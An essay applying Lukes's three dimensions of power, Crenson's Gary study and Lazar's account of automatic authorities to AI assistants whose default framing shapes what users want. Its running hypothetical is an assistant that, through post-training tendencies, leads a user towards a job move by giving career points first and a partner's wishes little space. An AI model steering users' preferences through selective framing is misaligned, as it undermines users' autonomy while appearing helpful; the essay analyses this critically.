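# Lukes's Third Dimension of Power and AI Assistants That Shape What Users Want

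## The three dimensions of power and the question AI assistants raise

In politics and social life, power is the capacity of some people to get others to comply. In 1974 the British social theorist Steven Lukes argued in a book that it has three dimensions. The powerful may win an open conflict. They may keep an issue off the agenda, so that nobody gets to decide it. Or they may shape what other people perceive, believe and want, so that those people have no grievance to voice and no conflict begins. This last kind, third-dimensional power, is the hardest to observe, and Lukes (2005) argues in *Power*, the enlarged edition of the book, that it is also the most effective.

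Lukes's examples were a steel company, the churches and the Indian caste system. People now consult conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about decisions on work, money and family, and how a system presents a choice can affect what the person wants. Whether this is third-dimensional power, and who would hold it, depends partly on facts about the systems and partly on how "power" should be defined.

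### The community power debate

Lukes joined a debate about who runs the United States. In a 1953 study of Atlanta's leaders, the sociologist Floyd Hunter concluded that a small group of men controlled the city's policy and that most residents had no voice in it. C. Wright Mills made a similar argument about the whole country in *The Power Elite* (1956). Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, complained that neither had tested the claim. He wrote in 1958 that to show a ruling elite exists, a researcher must first say exactly who belongs to it. The researcher must then collect a fair sample of important decisions on which the elite and other groups disagreed, and find that the elite regularly got its way.

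Dahl ran a test of this kind in New Haven, Connecticut, and published the results in *Who Governs?* (1961). He studied decisions in three areas: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. For each decision, he recorded whose proposals passed, whose failed and who vetoed someone else's, then added up each participant's successes and defeats. Different people generally had the best record in each area. Dahl concluded that no single elite governed New Haven, and researchers who used this method became known as pluralists. The method relied on a definition from a 1957 paper, which said that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

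In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that researchers who count wins and losses miss power exercised before a decision is made. A group with enough influence over a community's values and rules of procedure can stop a threatening issue from ever coming to a decision. They found an example in Dahl's own material on New Haven, where a citizens' commission neither initiated nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission was close to powerless, but he also remarked that the mayor was very good at guessing what it would support. Bachrach and Baratz suggested that the commission may have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would have fought.

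They called this second face of power "nondecision-making". Under attack from the pluralists, they limited the idea in a later book to cases where somebody has a grievance, even a private one that never reached the political system. If a researcher can find no grievance, they wrote, the presumption must be that people really do agree.

Lukes would not accept that presumption. People may have no grievance because they can imagine no alternative to their situation, or because they have come to value it, and someone else's power may have caused this. Assuming that people who stay silent really agree rules out, by definition, the possibility that their agreement was manipulated.

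Accounts of the debate often make Dahl sound naive, and Baldwin rightly objects to this in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. *Who Governs?* contains cases of agenda control and of leaders who shape their constituents' preferences. Dahl had also conceded in 1958 that an elite might have enough influence over ideas and attitudes to produce a false consensus, but he doubted that anyone could confirm this without examining a series of concrete decisions. Baldwin thinks the debate was far more about methods and measurement than about the concept of power. That seems right, at least on the shaping of wants, since Dahl and Lukes both thought that leaders could shape what people want but disagreed about how a researcher could show that this had happened when nobody complains.

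### One town and its largest employer

The town of Gary, Indiana, illustrates the three dimensions. US Steel built Gary and made it prosperous, but the mills also made its air filthy. Matthew Crenson, whose 1971 study of air pollution Lukes discusses at length, compared Gary with neighbouring East Chicago. The two had similar populations and equally bad air, but East Chicago had several steel companies instead of one. East Chicago took action to clean its air in 1949, while Gary did not do so until 1962.

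Suppose a councillor in Gary proposes a limit on smoke, US Steel lobbies against it, and the council votes it down. US Steel has exercised power in the first dimension, and an observer using Dahl's method would record a success for the company.

For a long time, there was no open fight over air pollution in Gary. Crenson found that the company's reputation for power kept the issue from coming up, without the company doing anything. One campaigner remembered executives who would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible, and then do nothing. The campaigner wished there had been a fight, because something might have come of it. People had a complaint but could not turn it into a public issue, which is the second dimension of power.

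The evidence from Gary only partly illustrates the third dimension, so a hypothetical case is useful. Suppose the residents have grown up thinking that smoke is simply what a working town smells like. They do not complain in public or at home, and they would tell a survey that they are content. Lukes would still ask whether US Steel, or the institutions around it, helped produce that contentment, and whether the residents would otherwise have wanted clean air. He places Crenson's study on the borderline between the second and third dimensions because Crenson argues that local institutions can affect "what people choose to care about".

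A steel town may also stay quiet about pollution because its workers know the air is bad but accept it for the wages. Lukes deals with this possibility by assuming, in parentheses, that pollution control would not have caused job losses. Baldwin answers that this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter", since people have several interests at once and have to trade them off. If clean air did threaten jobs, the silence in Gary may have been a considered choice, and a researcher who attributed it to power would misjudge the people there.

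### What an assistant is and who sets its habits

An assistant is a conversational AI system that people ask for information, advice or help. It is built on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. A model with only this training tends to continue the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions.

An assistant's maker, the company that trains it and decides how it behaves, turns the raw model into something useful in a later stage called post-training, which sets the model's manner, values and habits of response. In one common method, people or a second model following written principles compare several replies to the same request, and training then makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. Much of what post-training produces is tendencies, such as beginning with a list, being cautious about medical matters, or closing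 with a question. The maker does not write a rule for every question a user might ask.

A default is what an assistant does when the user has not asked for anything different. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini identical instructions and opened every conversation with the same question. The median first reply was 191 words long from Claude, 151 from ChatGPT and 87 from Gemini. Users can change a default by asking, if they notice it. According to earlier research that Rahman and colleagues cite, language models also default to Western writing conventions and pull non-Western users' prose toward them unless those users ask for something else.

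Framing is the choice of which considerations to raise, in what order, in what words and at what length. Every answer to an open question has a framing, because no answer can include everything or put everything first. Even an assistant instructed not to recommend anything will give some considerations more space than others.

Many people bring AI assistants open questions of this kind. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, report a May 2026 survey of US adults, 65% of whom had used a language model in the previous week. Among those who use language models, 43% said they used them for major decisions, 34% said a model had played a role in a career change, and 17% said one had played a role in choosing a new place to live. While 22% of users said they had felt manipulated, that number is hard to read as a measure of third-dimensional power, since people subject to such power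 would mostly not feel it.

### A better-paid job in another city

Rahman and colleagues describe a dilemma that shows how the question can arise in a single conversation. Someone has an offer of a better-paid job in another city, but their partner prefers the city where they live now. The person asks an assistant what to consider.

Suppose the assistant recommends nothing. Its reply covers both sides, and everything in it is true. But it starts with several paragraphs about the user's career, covering the salary, the seniority and the openings that might follow in a few years. The partner's wish to stay comes afterwards and gets a few lines. The user asks more questions, mostly about the points that came first, and by the end of the conversation wants the job more than before. If asked, the user would call the exchange helpful.

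The change of mind is assumed, but it is plausible. Rahman and colleagues measured a temporary shift towards personal over social values after conversations of at most ten minutes. However, their participants were advising someone else and had no job offer of their own to consider.

Dahl's method would detect no power in this conversation. The user never disagreed with the assistant or its maker, so nobody won a contested decision. The second dimension doesn't apply either, although the order of topics in a reply is a sort of agenda. Bachrach and Baratz came to require a grievance that somebody keeps from being heard, and this user has none. The assistant would have fully answered a question about the partner at any point. If the conversation involves an exercise of power over the user, it must be power in the third dimension.

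The comparison with Gary is imperfect in ways that matter. US Steel had an obvious reason to prefer silence about smoke, but it is far from clear what an assistant's maker gains when one user leans towards moving. It is also harder to say who holds the power. In a preface written in 2025 and published by Circus Bazaar, Lukes attributes power to individual or collective agents, not to machines or algorithms. On that view, the maker could hold power over the user, but the assistant could not. Like Baldwin's steelworker, the user also has more than one interest at stake, since money and advancement matter and so does the relationship. An evening with an ambitious friend might have produced the same new enthusiasm for the job, and hardly anyone would describe the friend as powerful.

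There are four positions on the case. For Lukes, shaping the user's wants is power if it secures the user's compliance and works against the user's real interests, meaning what the user would want if they could choose independently of that power. Others hold that assistants or their makers do have third-dimensional power, because one company's post-training choices set the framing that a great many people encounter when making decisions. The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault held that power works through free choices, by arranging how people understand and govern themselves. On this view, it is doubtful that the user has any wants unaffected by power. The objection from socialization is that everybody gets their wants from family, school, friends and the media, and that an assistant whose framing makes a job look more attractive is one more such influence.

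## Lukes's position: shaping wants is power when it works against a person's interests

People affect one another constantly, and very little of this is power. A neighbour's new car makes someone want one too, and a good teacher gets a pupil interested in chemistry. Anyone who defines power has to explain which ways of affecting people count, and Lukes starts from this problem. His 1974 argument appears almost unaltered on pages 14 to 59 of the 2005 edition, and he has kept it in every edition since, most recently a February 2026 reissue.

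Lukes argues that all talk of power shares the idea that A somehow affects B (p. 30). For the effect to count as power, it must also be significant, and Lukes judges significance by how the effect bears on B's interests. He therefore defines A as exercising power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests.

Under Lukes's definition, shaping a person's wants is power only if it also goes against their interests, although a passage three pages earlier, read alone, suggests that it is always power. There he suggested, in a rhetorical question, that the supreme exercise of power is to get other people to have the desires you want them to have. In 1974 Lukes would not have called the chemistry teacher's influence power, even though it may have changed a pupil's wants more deeply than any advertiser will.

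### Power, influence and persuasion

On page 36, Lukes maps the terms related to power by whether A's interests conflict with B's. Coercion, force and manipulation involve a conflict, which may be observable or latent, meaning that it would break out if B became aware of B's own interests. Where there is no conflict, A can influence B without exercising power, for instance by encouragement. Authority may exist with or without a conflict. A conductor, for example, has authority but no power over an orchestra that follows because everyone wants a good concert.

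The theorists Talcott Parsons and Hannah Arendt had instead defined power as something people have together when they pursue shared goals or act in concert. Lukes objects that their definitions leave out the people whose opposition somebody overcomes or averts, even though students of power have mostly cared about those people. He adds that one can still say whatever Parsons and Arendt wanted to say about cooperation by using the word "influence".

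Lukes answers "both yes and no" to the question of whether rational persuasion is a form of power. Suppose A gives B good reasons, and B changes course because of them. A has caused B to think or do something B would not otherwise have thought or done, which makes it power, but B accepted the reasons autonomously, so the reasons, or B's acceptance of them, seem responsible for the change. Lukes sees no way to resolve this and suspects a basic conflict between explaining what people do by causes and explaining it by their reasons.

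It is harder to tell persuasion from manipulation when A's reasons are all good but A has chosen which to mention. B can weigh and freely accept each reason A gives, but cannot weigh the ones A left out or easily notice that A put the strongest opposing reasons last. Whether A has persuaded or manipulated B then depends on how much of A's selection B could see, a question Lukes does not address.

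### What an attribution of power must show

Lukes writes on pages 43 and 44 that anyone who says A exercised power over B is making two claims. The first is the counterfactual claim that B would have thought, wanted or acted differently without A. The second is about the mechanism by which A brought about this difference or prevented the alternative.

An open conflict provides the counterfactual. If B wanted a smoke limit and A defeated it, B would otherwise have had the limit, or at least kept trying to get it. Lukes suggests this is one reason so many researchers insisted that power requires visible conflict. When B never disagreed, a researcher needs another reason to believe that B would have wanted something else.

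"Without A" is also too simple. Suppose two newspapers both campaign against a new tax, and either campaign alone would have turned a certain reader against it. The reader would still oppose the tax without one of the papers, so neither made a difference to the result, yet it would be odd to say that neither exercised power. Lukes therefore distinguishes two senses of exercising power. In the effective sense, A makes the difference. In the operative sense, A does enough to change B, but so does somebody else, and the counterfactual has to remove both. He admits on page 52 that identifying operative power is a separate problem and leaves it aside. This leaves a gap in his account when several influences push a person the same way, as they usually do.

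Lukes also notes that A can change B's course without getting the change A wanted. He speaks of a successful exercise of power, or of control, only when A secures B's compliance, which means that B ends up doing what A wishes.

### Power without intention

Lukes holds that companies, parties and other groups can exercise power, and that they can do so without knowing it (p. 42). He thus drops two assumptions of everyday speech, that power is exercised by individuals and that they do it on purpose. A group that has dominated a town for decades may be so secure that it has never noticed a possible challenger, and it would be strange to say that this made it less powerful.

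But dropping intention altogether would make everyone powerful, since every action has consequences nobody foresaw. Lukes proposes counting unforeseen consequences only if the agent could have found out about them. He argues that a drug company that unknowingly sells a dangerous drug exercises power over its customers, because its scientists and managers could have taken steps to discover the effects. Cigarette companies did not exercise this power before anybody supposed that smoking might be harmful.

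This position rests on Lukes's view that saying who has power means assigning responsibility for certain consequences (p. 58). It follows that there is no power where nobody could have acted differently. Lukes later gives the example of housing in large cities, where many people cannot find a decent home they can afford because renters, lenders, developers and planners all pursue their own ends. Nobody designed this outcome, and he treats it as a structural problem. But he considers politicians powerful if they could do something about it and don't, because they are responsible for leaving it as it is.

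### Who decides what a person's interests are

The argument depends on B's interests, so it matters how anyone could know them. Lukes thinks that different answers go with different politics. In his rough sketch, a liberal takes people's interests to be what they actually prefer. A reformist also counts preferences that the political system has hidden. A radical holds that a system that works against people may also have produced their wants, and in such cases relates their interests to what they would want if they were able to choose. The third dimension uses "real interests" in this radical sense. In a note, Lukes compares this view with the political theorist William Connolly's proposal that one policy is more in a person's interest than another if the person would choose it after experiencing the results of both.

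Letting A decide what B really wants is dangerous, because A could then override B and claim to be serving B. Lukes addresses this on pages 36 and 37 by asking whether A can exercise power over B in B's real interests. Suppose a mayor bans coal stoves against the residents' wishes, and years later the residents are free to repeal the ban but decide to keep it. One answer is that the mayor had power over them until they recognized their interest. Another is that people have a real interest in their own autonomy, so overriding them is never in their interests. Lukes finds the second answer attractive, but it would make nearly all influence count as power. He chooses the first, with the safeguard that identifying B's real interests is "not up to A, but to B". B must also be choosing under relative autonomy, in particular independently of A's power.

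Relative autonomy requires only that B be free of A's influence, not of every influence. The political theorist Ted Benton argued in 1981 that this safeguard fails. B is not choosing under those conditions and may never do so, so an observer has to work out what B would choose. The observer must also decide how much of A's power has to disappear before B's choice counts, and what to conclude if a third party, C, starts to influence B as A withdraws.

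Lukes replies on page 148 of the 2005 edition that the difficulties become less serious if real interests depend on the purpose and framework of an explanation. The investigator then has to justify that purpose and framework. On this view, there is no definitive list of real interests. Lukes gives an example of good evidence from women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members quickly stopped approving of traditions of deference that had once seemed right to them. He says the evidence is compelling if one can show that no other source was putting pressure on the women.

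This concession is larger than it looks, because B's real interests seemed in 1974 to be something a researcher could discover, but by 2005 they depend partly on what the researcher is trying to explain. The later position is easier to defend, but anyone who uses it must state which interest is at stake and why they chose it.

### Gary, East Chicago and 51 other cases

Crenson's study of air pollution is Lukes's main example of how to meet the two requirements. Crenson first showed that neither pollution levels nor population make-up alone could explain why some American cities acted on dirty air and others did not. He then compared Gary with East Chicago, which had acted thirteen years earlier. East Chicago had several steel companies, unlike Gary, but it also differed in having no strong party organization when it acted.

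US Steel continued to influence Gary after its reputation stopped keeping people quiet about air pollution. For some years the company frustrated attempts to raise the issue. It finally emerged largely because the state or federal government threatened to step in, and even then US Steel influenced the ordinance's contents without taking any action on it.

Two towns are weak evidence for a general claim, especially when they differ in both their employers and their parties, so Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was less likely to become a prominent issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry stayed silent about it. Strong parties usually held the issue back too. Crenson argued that this was because clean air helps everyone a little and costs a few companies a lot, so it gives party leaders little to trade with. But where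 industry seemed very powerful, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because it could use the issue to bargain for industry's support.

Lukes thinks this satisfies both requirements. People would rather not be poisoned, and East Chicago shows what a similar population did without a single dominant company, so there is good reason to believe the counterfactual. The mechanism is the company's reputation and inaction, which led others to anticipate its reaction. He is franker about the statistics in a note than in the main text. The highest correlation in the study was 0.61 and most were between 0.20 and 0.40, which he considers only weak support for a highly plausible hypothesis. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for about nine per cent of the variation between cities. In another note he accepts Kenneth Newton's criticism that asking about reputations led Crenson to look at the motives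 of industrialists and politicians and to neglect duller explanations, such as forms of city government that cope badly with pollution.

Gary was also an unusually easy case, and Lukes explains why on pages 48 and 49. Hardly anyone disputes that being poisoned is bad for people. The residents would very plausibly have chosen clean air, given the choice and fuller information. Gary could also be compared with other cities. Most alleged cases of shaped wants lack at least one of these features.

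The second depends on the assumption about jobs that Baldwin attacked. Lukes returned to that assumption in 2005. If Gary's steelworkers had to trade clean air against employment, he writes on page 148, their real interest was in making the two compatible, which would have required pollution controls throughout the United States. This answer is sensible, but it changes the counterfactual from a Gary in which US Steel did not intimidate the council to a country with different laws. US Steel could not have brought about those laws alone, so its responsibility for the silence in Gary is harder to establish on that basis.

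### Evidence when everybody seems content

When there is no comparison case like East Chicago, Lukes looks for indirect evidence. One kind comes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who noticed that people may profess one view of the world and act on another. The difference shows in abnormal times, when the apparatus of power is weaker. Gramsci's example was the Catholic Church, which suffered enormous losses when the French Revolution violently interrupted its relations with the faithful. Lukes also cites how Czechs reacted when the Communist government relaxed its controls in 1968.

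In normal times, a researcher can watch what people do when they see a chance to escape a low position. The sociologist M. N. Srinivas found people taking such chances even in the Indian caste system, where those at the bottom seem to accept the values that keep them there. Low castes often rose within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting Brahmin rites, although this was forbidden in theory.

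Lukes acknowledges that this evidence is ambiguous, since people who rise within a hierarchy may approve of it. He regards mass conversion as stronger evidence. At various times Untouchables, whom the caste system placed below all the castes, adopted Islam, Christianity or Buddhism because these religions preached equality. The largest recent conversion was to Buddhism in 1956, led by B. R. Ambedkar. Voting also had an effect. In one village, caste solidarity, respect for age and the importance of family status declined over five successive council elections.

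Lukes says such evidence can never be conclusive. One reason is Benton's third party. French revolutionaries did not leave the faithful to decide for themselves what they thought of the Church, and Ambedkar was a persuasive leader. People who change their minds when one power retreats may be expressing what they wanted all along, or they may be responding to whoever replaced it. The conversions are still strong evidence that not everyone at the bottom agreed with the system, but they are weaker evidence of what the converts would have wanted without anyone's influence.

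### Can anyone study what does not happen?

The pluralists had a general objection to all of this. Nelson Polsby wrote in 1963 that for every event, infinitely many things did not happen instead, and somebody has to decide which of them matter. Dahl's method had a reasonable chance of detecting cases where people in the community wanted something and failed to get it. But when only an outside observer thinks they should have wanted it, the observer is likely to prejudice the result. Raymond Wolfinger added in 1971 that if a theory predicts that people left to themselves would demand clean air, and they don't, then either somebody exercised power over them or the theory was wrong, and we can't tell which from their silence.

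Lukes answers on page 41 that power may exist in a given case even if it is hard or impossible to demonstrate. This is correct, but it is equally true of any invisible cause, so his argument also depends on the claim that such power can sometimes be shown. Crenson's comparison partly answers Wolfinger's objection. The prediction that people will demand clean air held where industry was less dominant, so the theory was not simply wrong. Without such a comparison, or at least some indirect evidence, Wolfinger's objection stands.

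### Are the dominated deceived or only pretending?

James Scott, a political scientist who studied peasant societies, doubted that domination shapes what people believe at all. His *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) opens with an Ethiopian proverb: "When the great lord passes, the wise peasant bows deeply and silently farts." Slaves, serfs and untouchables praised their masters in public because it was dangerous not to. They said what they thought in their own quarters and, in disguised form, in songs, jokes and folktales. Scott rejected both the theory that they believed in the values that justified their position and the more modest theory that they thought their position inevitable. Slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and almost always lost, which suggests that they were, if anything, too hopeful.

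Lukes accepts most of this as history. He replies (pp. 127–131) that Scott chose his evidence from societies held together by open force, which Scott himself believed makes people less willing to comply sincerely. Where no record of private talk survives, Scott tells us to read compliance as a tactic, which assumes the conclusion. The same person may also pretend about some matters and be sincere about others. Scott concedes this about the Appalachian miners whom the political scientist John Gaventa studied, since he grants that Gaventa's book supports the theories he rejects.

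Lukes is more convincing than Scott here, at least outside the societies Scott describes. Pretending makes sense when someone powerful is watching and can punish you. A person who asks an AI assistant for advice at home has no reason to fake enthusiasm for its suggestions.

A harder problem is that people can come to accept a bad situation without anyone making them. Lukes cites a survey that the economist Amartya Sen used, taken in India in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. When asked about their health, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although women were worse off in both health and nutrition. The widows' answers were a poor guide to their actual condition. But the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster compares this kind of adjustment to the fox who decides that the grapes it cannot reach are sour, and nobody had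 to exercise power over the fox. Elster thinks it implausible that rulers could deliberately produce such resignation. Lukes sees no reason why they couldn't, and repeats that power need not be deliberate. The survey figures alone cannot settle the disagreement, because they don't show why the widows answered as they did.

Critics find Lukes weakest on mechanisms. The blog post *Lukes on power* (October 2010) complains that he mostly analyses the meaning of the word and explains little about what allows one group to control another. That is fair to the 1974 essay, which borrows its one detailed mechanism from Crenson. The 2005 chapters do somewhat better. In them, Lukes quotes at length from John Stuart Mill's account of Victorian wives, who depended on their husbands for every privilege and were brought up to believe that submission was their nature. Mill identifies who benefits, the method,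 and why it works.

### What Lukes changed in 2005

By 2005 Lukes thought his definition had been a mistake. He had defined power by its exercise, but power is a capacity, which a person may have and never use. Power is also different from the resources behind it, as the United States learned in Vietnam, where superior weapons did not amount to power. Lukes had also treated A and B as if each had a single set of interests, when everybody has many interests, which often conflict.

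The most important change is that Lukes no longer treats power as necessarily harmful. Powerful people can advance the interests of those they have power over, as parents, teachers and therapists often do. The orchestra's conductor now counts as having power, and there is nothing wrong with that. Lukes decided that the 1974 essay had really been about only one kind of power, domination. On page 85 he describes domination as an ability to constrain other people's choices, by coercing them or securing their compliance, in a way that impedes them from living "as their own nature and judgment dictate". The phrase comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza.

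In Lukes's 1974 account, to say that a company had power over people was already to accuse it of something, but in his 2005 account the statement is neutral and an accuser must also show domination. Lukes still has to separate harmful shaping from the rest. He borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who pointed out that people generally come to like the foods their culture fed them as children. Calling that domination would make the word useless. An influence dominates a person only if it obstructs something, such as a desire, a purpose or an interest, which again raises the question of what the person's real interests are.

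### The job offer again

On this account, the conversation about the job in another city is not yet a case of domination. The assistant's framing may have changed what the user wanted, but a good teacher might do that too. An investigator would first have to establish whether the user would have wanted the job any less if the reply had begun with the partner and given the partner as much space as the career. If an ambitious friend had been saying the same things all week, the framing might have been enough to change the user's mind even though the user would have wanted the job just as much without it. In that case, the maker at most exercised power in the operative sense.

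Post-training gives the assistant a tendency to put career matters first, the user asks about whatever came first, and the conversation continues from there. Since Lukes attributes power only to agents, the responsibility would fall on the assistant's maker. Like the drug company, the maker would be responsible even if nobody there intended the effect, provided its staff could have discovered the tendency by reading a few hundred replies.

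The user's interests are the hardest part to establish. The user has an interest in money and advancement and another in the relationship, and an investigator who assumed that love matters more than a salary would be doing what Polsby warned against. Only the user can decide which matters more, by choosing at some distance from the assistant's influence, with a proper understanding of both options and ideally, if Connolly is right, after some experience of both lives. If the user would still take the job, the maker has influenced the decision without wronging anyone, but if the user would have stayed, the maker may have wronged them.

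Even then, the charge of domination would be incomplete, because domination also means securing compliance, and it is hard to say what the user has complied with when the maker has no preference about where the user lives. The charge would be more convincing if the user came to want something the maker does want, such as to bring the next big decision to the assistant instead of to their partner. The maker's lack of gain from the move does not weaken the charge, since Lukes requires only that domination not harm the interests of the powerful (p. 86).

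## The view that assistants or their makers hold this power

The argument for applying Lukes's concept to assistants starts from their reach. A maker's choices affect how an assistant presents a decision, such as whether to move to another city, to everyone who asks about it, even though the maker may have no opinion on what any one user should do. US Steel's reputation kept an issue from being raised in one town, while ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion users a week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026). These users ask for the advice themselves, often in private. Few of them ever see a second version of a reply that would show what the first one played down, and if the framing changes what they want, they will have nothing to complain about.

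### From the maker's choices to what the user reads

In the job offer example, the reply put the career first. That order could have several origins, each involving both people's decisions and the model's learning.

The maker's staff choose which text collections to train the model on and what to filter out, but nobody chooses what all that text implies about careers. If most articles and forum posts about job offers discuss salary and promotion, a model trained to predict that text will pick up the emphasis along with the grammar.

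Makers may also write principles for how the assistant should behave. People choose every word of these, but a principle such as "give concrete, useful advice" could favour a job over a partner without mentioning either, because a salary is easier to make concrete than a partner's attachment to a city. Ratings can have a similar effect. The maker selects the raters and writes their instructions. If raters tend to like replies that open with specifics, training will make such openings more common, although no rater compared the importance of work and love.

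Other choices come after training. The maker, or a business that builds a product on the model, can add instructions before every conversation, usually where the user can't see them. Whoever writes "keep replies short" decides the length, but which considerations the model then leaves out depends on what it has learned. Some assistants also store facts from earlier conversations. A user who spent months asking for help with a promotion may get a reply suited to an ambitious person. The user supplied those facts but didn't choose how much the assistant would rely on them. Paid placement depends least on what the model has learned, because advertisers submit the ads and the maker sets the rules for showing them.

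In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, a paper later updated to cover OpenAI's GPT-4, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) describes how hard it is to trace an effect on a user to its source. The effect could have come from GPT-4's training data, its initial training, later rounds of feedback, or the surrounding software, which has its own filters. OpenAI released a 100-page technical paper and another 60 pages on risks, but disclosed neither the training data nor the model's size.

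Outsiders therefore can't trace the career-first order to its source, and the maker's own engineers may not be able to either. But the engineers can still change it. They can ask the assistant the question a thousand times with small variations, measure how much of each answer is about the partner, and retrain the model on ratings that reward a different balance. Lukes requires a mechanism before anyone may attribute power. The mechanism here includes many learned steps, but people chose the inputs to those steps and can change the results.

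### Lazar's account of power over others

Lazar's later *Automatic Authorities* (2024) gives a general account of power that covers assistants. Automatic authorities are automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by largely determining what those others may know and have, and what their options are.

Lazar starts from Dahl's definition of power and lists three ways A can change what B does. Suppose Alice wants Bob to hand over his employer's secrets. She can affect his interests directly, for instance by breaking his arm. She can change his options by threatening to break it, so that he can no longer stay silent without being hurt. Or she can change his beliefs and desires by showing him evidence that releasing the secrets would benefit society. Lazar counts even this last method as power, although Alice has told Bob nothing false. Lukes could not decide whether rational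 persuasion was a form of power.

Makers change users' options when an assistant refuses a request, such as one for a picture of a celebrity. They describe these refusals as aligning the model with human values. Lazar thinks this is partly true, but the maker is also using the model to govern its users. Makers affect users' beliefs and desires when an assistant selects and summarises information. Lazar argues that search engines and other platforms cannot avoid this kind of power, because people disagree about which information matters, so no selection is neutral. The power becomes stronger if people come to rely on an assistant to select and retell information.

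Lazar measures power by its degree (how large and robust A's effect on B can be), its scope (how much of B's life it covers), and its concentration (how many people A has such power over). In the job example, the degree is probably small, since the user already had reasons to take the job. The scope is wide, because the same person may ask about both a rash and a mortgage, and the concentration is extremely high.

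Small effects can also add up. Lazar imagines an evenly divided electorate in which A can influence each voter by a fraction of a per cent. A has very little power over any one voter but a great deal over the result. Hypothetical rates show how this could apply to ChatGPT. If one weekly user in a thousand asked about moving for work, and the framing of the answer tipped one in a hundred of them towards going, that would make 12,000 decisions a week. They would all go the same way, because the users share a default. Advice from a billion people's friends would vary far more, with some favouring going and others staying, so its effects would partly cancel out.

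This is the best reason to take the maker's power seriously even when its effect on each user is slight. But it holds only if the effect exists and pushes most users in the same direction, which the example assumes without showing.

### Power that does good

In 1974 Lukes counted A's effect on B as power only if it went against B's interests. Lazar has no such condition and holds that A can have power over B, use it entirely for B's benefit, and still owe B a justification.

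Part of the reason is individual freedom, which on some theories includes acting on authentic desires and accurate beliefs. Lazar also appeals to social equality. If A can shape B's life and B cannot shape A's, they are on unequal terms however kindly A behaves. A third reason is collective self-determination, the idea that people should help set the terms they all live under. Good results may outweigh these objections, but Lazar thinks they don't answer them. To answer them, A must use power for justified ends, follow proper procedures, and be the right party to hold the power. Lazar calls these the "what", "how" and "who" standards.

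Contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic shows why the "who" standard is separate. On most phones, tracing apps worked properly only if they used a protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support the manual tracing that health authorities were doing. The companies may have struck the right balance, but Lazar argues that public health authorities in democracies should have made that decision.

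Suppose a maker learned that users who get career-first replies are, on average, happier a year later. Under Lukes's 1974 account, the maker would have exercised no power over them, while under his 2005 account it would have power without domination. Lazar would still ask who gave a company the right to influence how a large part of the population weighs work against love, and how a user who disagreed could find out or object.

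These are reasonable questions that someone testing only for harm would never ask. The drawback is that this view also covers newspapers and textbook publishers, which shape the beliefs and desires of people who have little influence over them in return. Lazar reduces this problem by reserving the strictest procedures for governing, which means setting and enforcing rules. An assistant enforces a rule when it refuses a request, but not when it mentions the salary before the partner, so its maker presumably owes users less explanation for the assistant's framing than for its refusals. Lazar also treats power as one-way, which fits assistants imperfectly. No single user can change ChatGPT's defaults, but users together can, through their ratings and by leaving.

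### Who holds the power

*What's Wrong with Domination?*, an article on the 2005 edition of Lukes's book, criticizes Lukes for concentrating on the condition of being dominated and not adequately defining who dominates. This criticism matters more for assistants than for steel companies, because either the assistant or its maker could hold the power.

Lukes thinks an assistant cannot hold this power, because he links power to responsibility. He also thinks AI models lack the capacity for independent judgement that lets humans stand back and tell what is moral from what is merely customary. In the preface that Circus Bazaar published, he deliberately says little else about AI, because he thinks nobody can be confident about its impact while it is still developing. He adds only that it obviously empowers people with the expertise to use it over people without.

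Lukes relies here on a 2025 paper by Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, who argue that large models are cultural and social technologies rather than intelligent agents in the making. Like print, libraries and internet search, the models give people access to what other people have produced. A large model condenses more human writing than anyone could read. The four also compare large models to markets, states and bureaucracies, which gather information and coordinate decisions too.

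Lazar, by contrast, thinks an assistant can itself hold power. In Lazar's view, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A system that only applies rules its designers wrote may be no more than their tool, and if they effectively control it, they hold the power. But a system might meet the conditions if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it operates too fast and too widely for its designers to control. Lazar regards ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users, and says this does not require them to be conscious or to be moral agents.

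### A skew that nobody chose

These views lead to different conclusions when an assistant learns a bias that nobody intended. Suppose nobody at the maker wanted the assistant to put career first in its replies, or knows that it does. The assistant picked up this emphasis from its training text, raters strengthened it by preferring specific answers, and it now reaches everyone who asks about a job.

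Lazar's conditions are hard to apply to this example. The assistant affects the user, and it could have ordered the reply differently, as it would have if the user had asked. Nobody can supervise millions of conversations as they happen, but the maker's staff can discover a general tendency and try to train it away. Because the tendency is what matters here, the maker has effective control and so holds the power. The case for attributing power to the assistant would be stronger if repeated retraining failed to remove the skew.

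If Farrell and colleagues are right, the assistant is like a library catalogue that happens to list career guides first. A catalogue has no power over readers, though a librarian may. Their comparison with markets is less reassuring, because theorists of power have argued for decades about market outcomes that nobody intended. If the assistant is a technology, it cannot hold this power itself, but it doesn't follow that anyone else does.

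The political scientist Keith Dowding would suspect that the maker is simply lucky. He builds on the philosopher Brian Barry, whose view Lukes and Haglund (2005) set out in *Power and Luck* before criticising Dowding's. Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. If Mexico's interests tend to match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but no more powerful. Dowding adds that some groups are systematically lucky because of how society is structured.

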